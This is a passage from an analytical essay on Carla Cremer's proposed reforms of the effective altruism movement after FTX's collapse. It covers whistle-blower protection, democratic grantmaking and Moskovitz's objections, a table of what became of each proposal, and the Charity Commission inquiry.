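In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for reforms of this kind, then sent a final e-mail to his team. She writes that he told her the movement's leaders had quite diverse opinions. By her account, she was "entirely unsuccessful" in getting anybody to adopt her suggestions.

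### After FTX

When FTX collapsed nine months later, Cremer's warnings seemed prophetic, although she agreed with critics that they had been too vague to count as predictions. In her Vox essay, she argues that effective altruists had relied on individuals with good intentions instead of institutions that could limit the damage when someone turned out to be untrustworthy. She sees this, rather than longtermism or utilitarianism, as the root of the problem. She thinks rewards for whistle-blowers and democratic control of grants would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried.

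She also describes a leaked 2019 document in which somebody at the Centre for Effective Altruism drafted a system for scoring people at its conferences. People who worked directly for the movement or on AI scored highest, and those who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low. An IQ below 120 earned no points. The person responsible told her that they had dropped the idea and agreed to inform the community, but she says they never did. That failure to disclose is a better argument for her reforms than the scores, since the system was only a draft and organisations often consider bad ideas.

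Her argument about whistle-blowers is stronger than her argument about voting. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that several of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about him years before the collapse. A formal process might have forced those leaders to investigate. A vote might not have helped. According to *Doing EA Better*, a commenter who gave well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried received so many downvotes that they eventually deleted the comment. Because votes are weighted, it is hard to tell how many people disagreed, but the episode gives little reason to think ordinary members would have been more suspicious than their leaders.

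Cremer's proposal that each institution halve its reliance on the movement's funders would have helped even if nobody had suspected FTX of anything. An institute that got 80% of its income from FTX would have lost that money when FTX failed. With 40% from FTX and the rest from a university and a government grant, it would have had a bad year but might have kept most of its staff. Cremer concedes that ordinary safeguards aren't enough on their own, since the energy company Enron evaded its own thorough rules for reporting conflicts of interest.

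In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the movement's regular survey, asked effective altruists about FTX. Most said they still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. The true share was probably higher, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

Many members were ready to discuss reform. In December 2022, users of the thread *What specific changes should we as a community make* voted for ideas such as an anonymous whistle-blowing line. *Doing EA Better* then combined many of Cremer's proposals with new ones and added deadlines. It called for whistle-blower protection within six months, an independent foundation to investigate the movement within a year, and the breakup of the largest funders into smaller ones within three years.

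Some readers objected that the proposals were inconsistent. If an organisation hired many outsiders, as the group wanted, and then let its staff make decisions, it might soon stop being an effective altruist organisation. Others thought that so many left-wing proposals would drive away conservatives and leave the movement with nothing distinctive to offer. These are good objections to adopting the whole list, but they don't apply to protecting whistle-blowers or publishing conflicts of interest.

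### Whose money is it?

*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, the most direct reply to Cremer's funding proposal, argues that if Moskovitz and Tuna choose to give away their fortune, other effective altruists have no obvious right to vote on where it goes. Moskovitz joined the discussion himself and wrote that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal, partly because he didn't like having so much responsibility, but had found the problem of deciding who would vote "a complete non-starter".

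Effective altruism has no membership list, and Moskovitz thought people would join just to control the money. If 5,000 members could vote on $500 million a year, an outside group could bring in 5,001 people, pay their dues of $100 each and win every vote for about $500,000. He cited a near-takeover of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, in San Francisco in 2015. He also feared that voters would choose popular causes such as climate change over neglected ones.

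Moskovitz said he knew of no clear example of a successful democracy that wasn't based on where people live. But trade unions and cooperatives elect their leaders, and many have lasted for generations. They mostly spend their own members' money, though, so hostile outsiders have less to gain by joining.

Another commenter, from the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that people who work for the movement do have a claim on the money. Many gave up well-paid careers because they trusted others to earn and donate on behalf of them all. Lightcone pays its staff 30% less than they could earn in industry, so someone who could earn $300,000 gives up $90,000 a year. On this view, donors have benefited from the workers' sacrifice and owe them some influence. But the commenter thought that influence should depend on how much good people had done, which would be far from democratic.

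An employee of Open Philanthropy suggested that the usual arguments for democracy would give a say to everyone affected, whereas effective altruists are a small, self-selected group. A vote by effective altruists on malaria nets would still leave out the Kenyans who sleep under them. This is a strong objection to treating collective funding decisions as a matter of justice, and *Democratising Risk* itself called for ordinary citizens to approve the field's proposals.

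This objection does less damage to the claim that more people would make better decisions, which Cremer had asked for experiments to test. Commenters suggested letting members vote on a small pot of money, or on grants that Open Philanthropy had narrowly accepted or rejected. Neither vote would require settling who owns the money or who counts as an effective altruist for all purposes. If members' choices among the borderline grants were no better than chance, the movement would have learned this without spending much money.

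### What became of the reforms

In 2023 Julia Wise, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald ran a project on how to reform the movement's organisations. According to The Nonlinear Library, which publishes audio versions of Forum posts, Wise read nearly every Forum post and comment about reform from the previous year. The organisers gathered about a dozen people with relevant interests, and the work took about two person-months. The three also listed projects that were too large for them, such as a team to monitor risks that affect several organisations at once.

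Their list, which also appears in *Further possible projects on EA reform*, openly explains why such projects fail. People who handled complaints had burned out or made decisions that those involved thought were bad. The table shows what became of Cremer's main proposals.

| Cremer's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each institution halves its reliance on the movement's funders within five years | FTX's collapse removed a large funder in 2022. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025 and was doing more work for other donors |
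| Legal, financial and social support for whistle-blowers | The 2023 reform project advised organisations to adopt written policies against retaliation and pointed them to a template |
| Full reports of funding sources and conflicts of interest | Open Philanthropy already published a database of its grants. Members called for stricter rules in January 2023 |
| Collective decisions about grants, starting with small experiments | Moskovitz considered collective control and rejected it in January 2023 |
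| An independent foundation to investigate the movement, with guaranteed funding | Organisations paid for one-off contests in 2022 and 2023 |
| A yearly forum where members vote on their worries and a central organisation promises to answer the top ones | Users organised their own votes in December 2022 and January 2023 |

Critics had the most success with reforms that organisations could adopt without giving up control. Even then, the whistle-blowing advice left each organisation to decide for itself. This is partly justified, because a formal scheme makes little sense in a team of four, where everybody would know who had complained. Staff at small organisations need somebody outside to report to, which takes money and cooperation between organisations.

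The change at Coefficient Giving brings in more donors, which makes effective altruism less vulnerable if one of them goes bankrupt. But if the donors all rely on the same staff to choose their grants, a researcher whom those staff distrust is no better off than before.

The deadline for breaking up the largest funders passed in January 2026, and Coefficient Giving was still a single organisation. Nobody who could have met the deadline had agreed to it. In *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform*, a Forum user suggested paying someone ordinary members trusted to work out the best version of a disputed reform before anyone rejected it. If the idea was bad, a detailed plan would expose its faults, and leaders could show after the next scandal that they had taken it seriously. Such a plan would have been especially useful for Cremer's proposals, because she never wrote out her reasons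 for them.

### Critics with power of their own

Effective altruism has also faced scrutiny it didn't invite. After FTX collapsed, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the Effective Ventures Foundation, which was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had received money from FTX. The regulator closed the inquiry about two years later, having found that the trustees acted quickly to protect the charity's funds.

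A regulator can demand documents and remove trustees, so unlike everyone who entered the contests, it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people it criticises. But the Commission examines whether trustees obey the law and look after a charity's money. It doesn't judge whether AI deserves more money than malaria or whether existential risk is a good concept, so most of *Democratising Risk* would fall outside its remit.

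Adversarial collaboration would suit those disputes better. Opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count for each side. *Doing EA Better* urged prominent effective altruists to try this with their critics. Cremer and Kemp could have tried it with a defender of differential technological development. They might have picked thirty past attempts to ban a technology, agreed that delays of at least ten years in more than half of them would strengthen Cremer and Kemp's case, and then asked historians to judge how long each attempt delayed the technology.

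Such a study might not change either side's mind, since few people changed theirs in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. But both sides would have to say publicly, before seeing the results, what evidence would count against their views. Neither the funders who praised *Democratising Risk* for its criticism nor the authors who criticised them ever had to do that.
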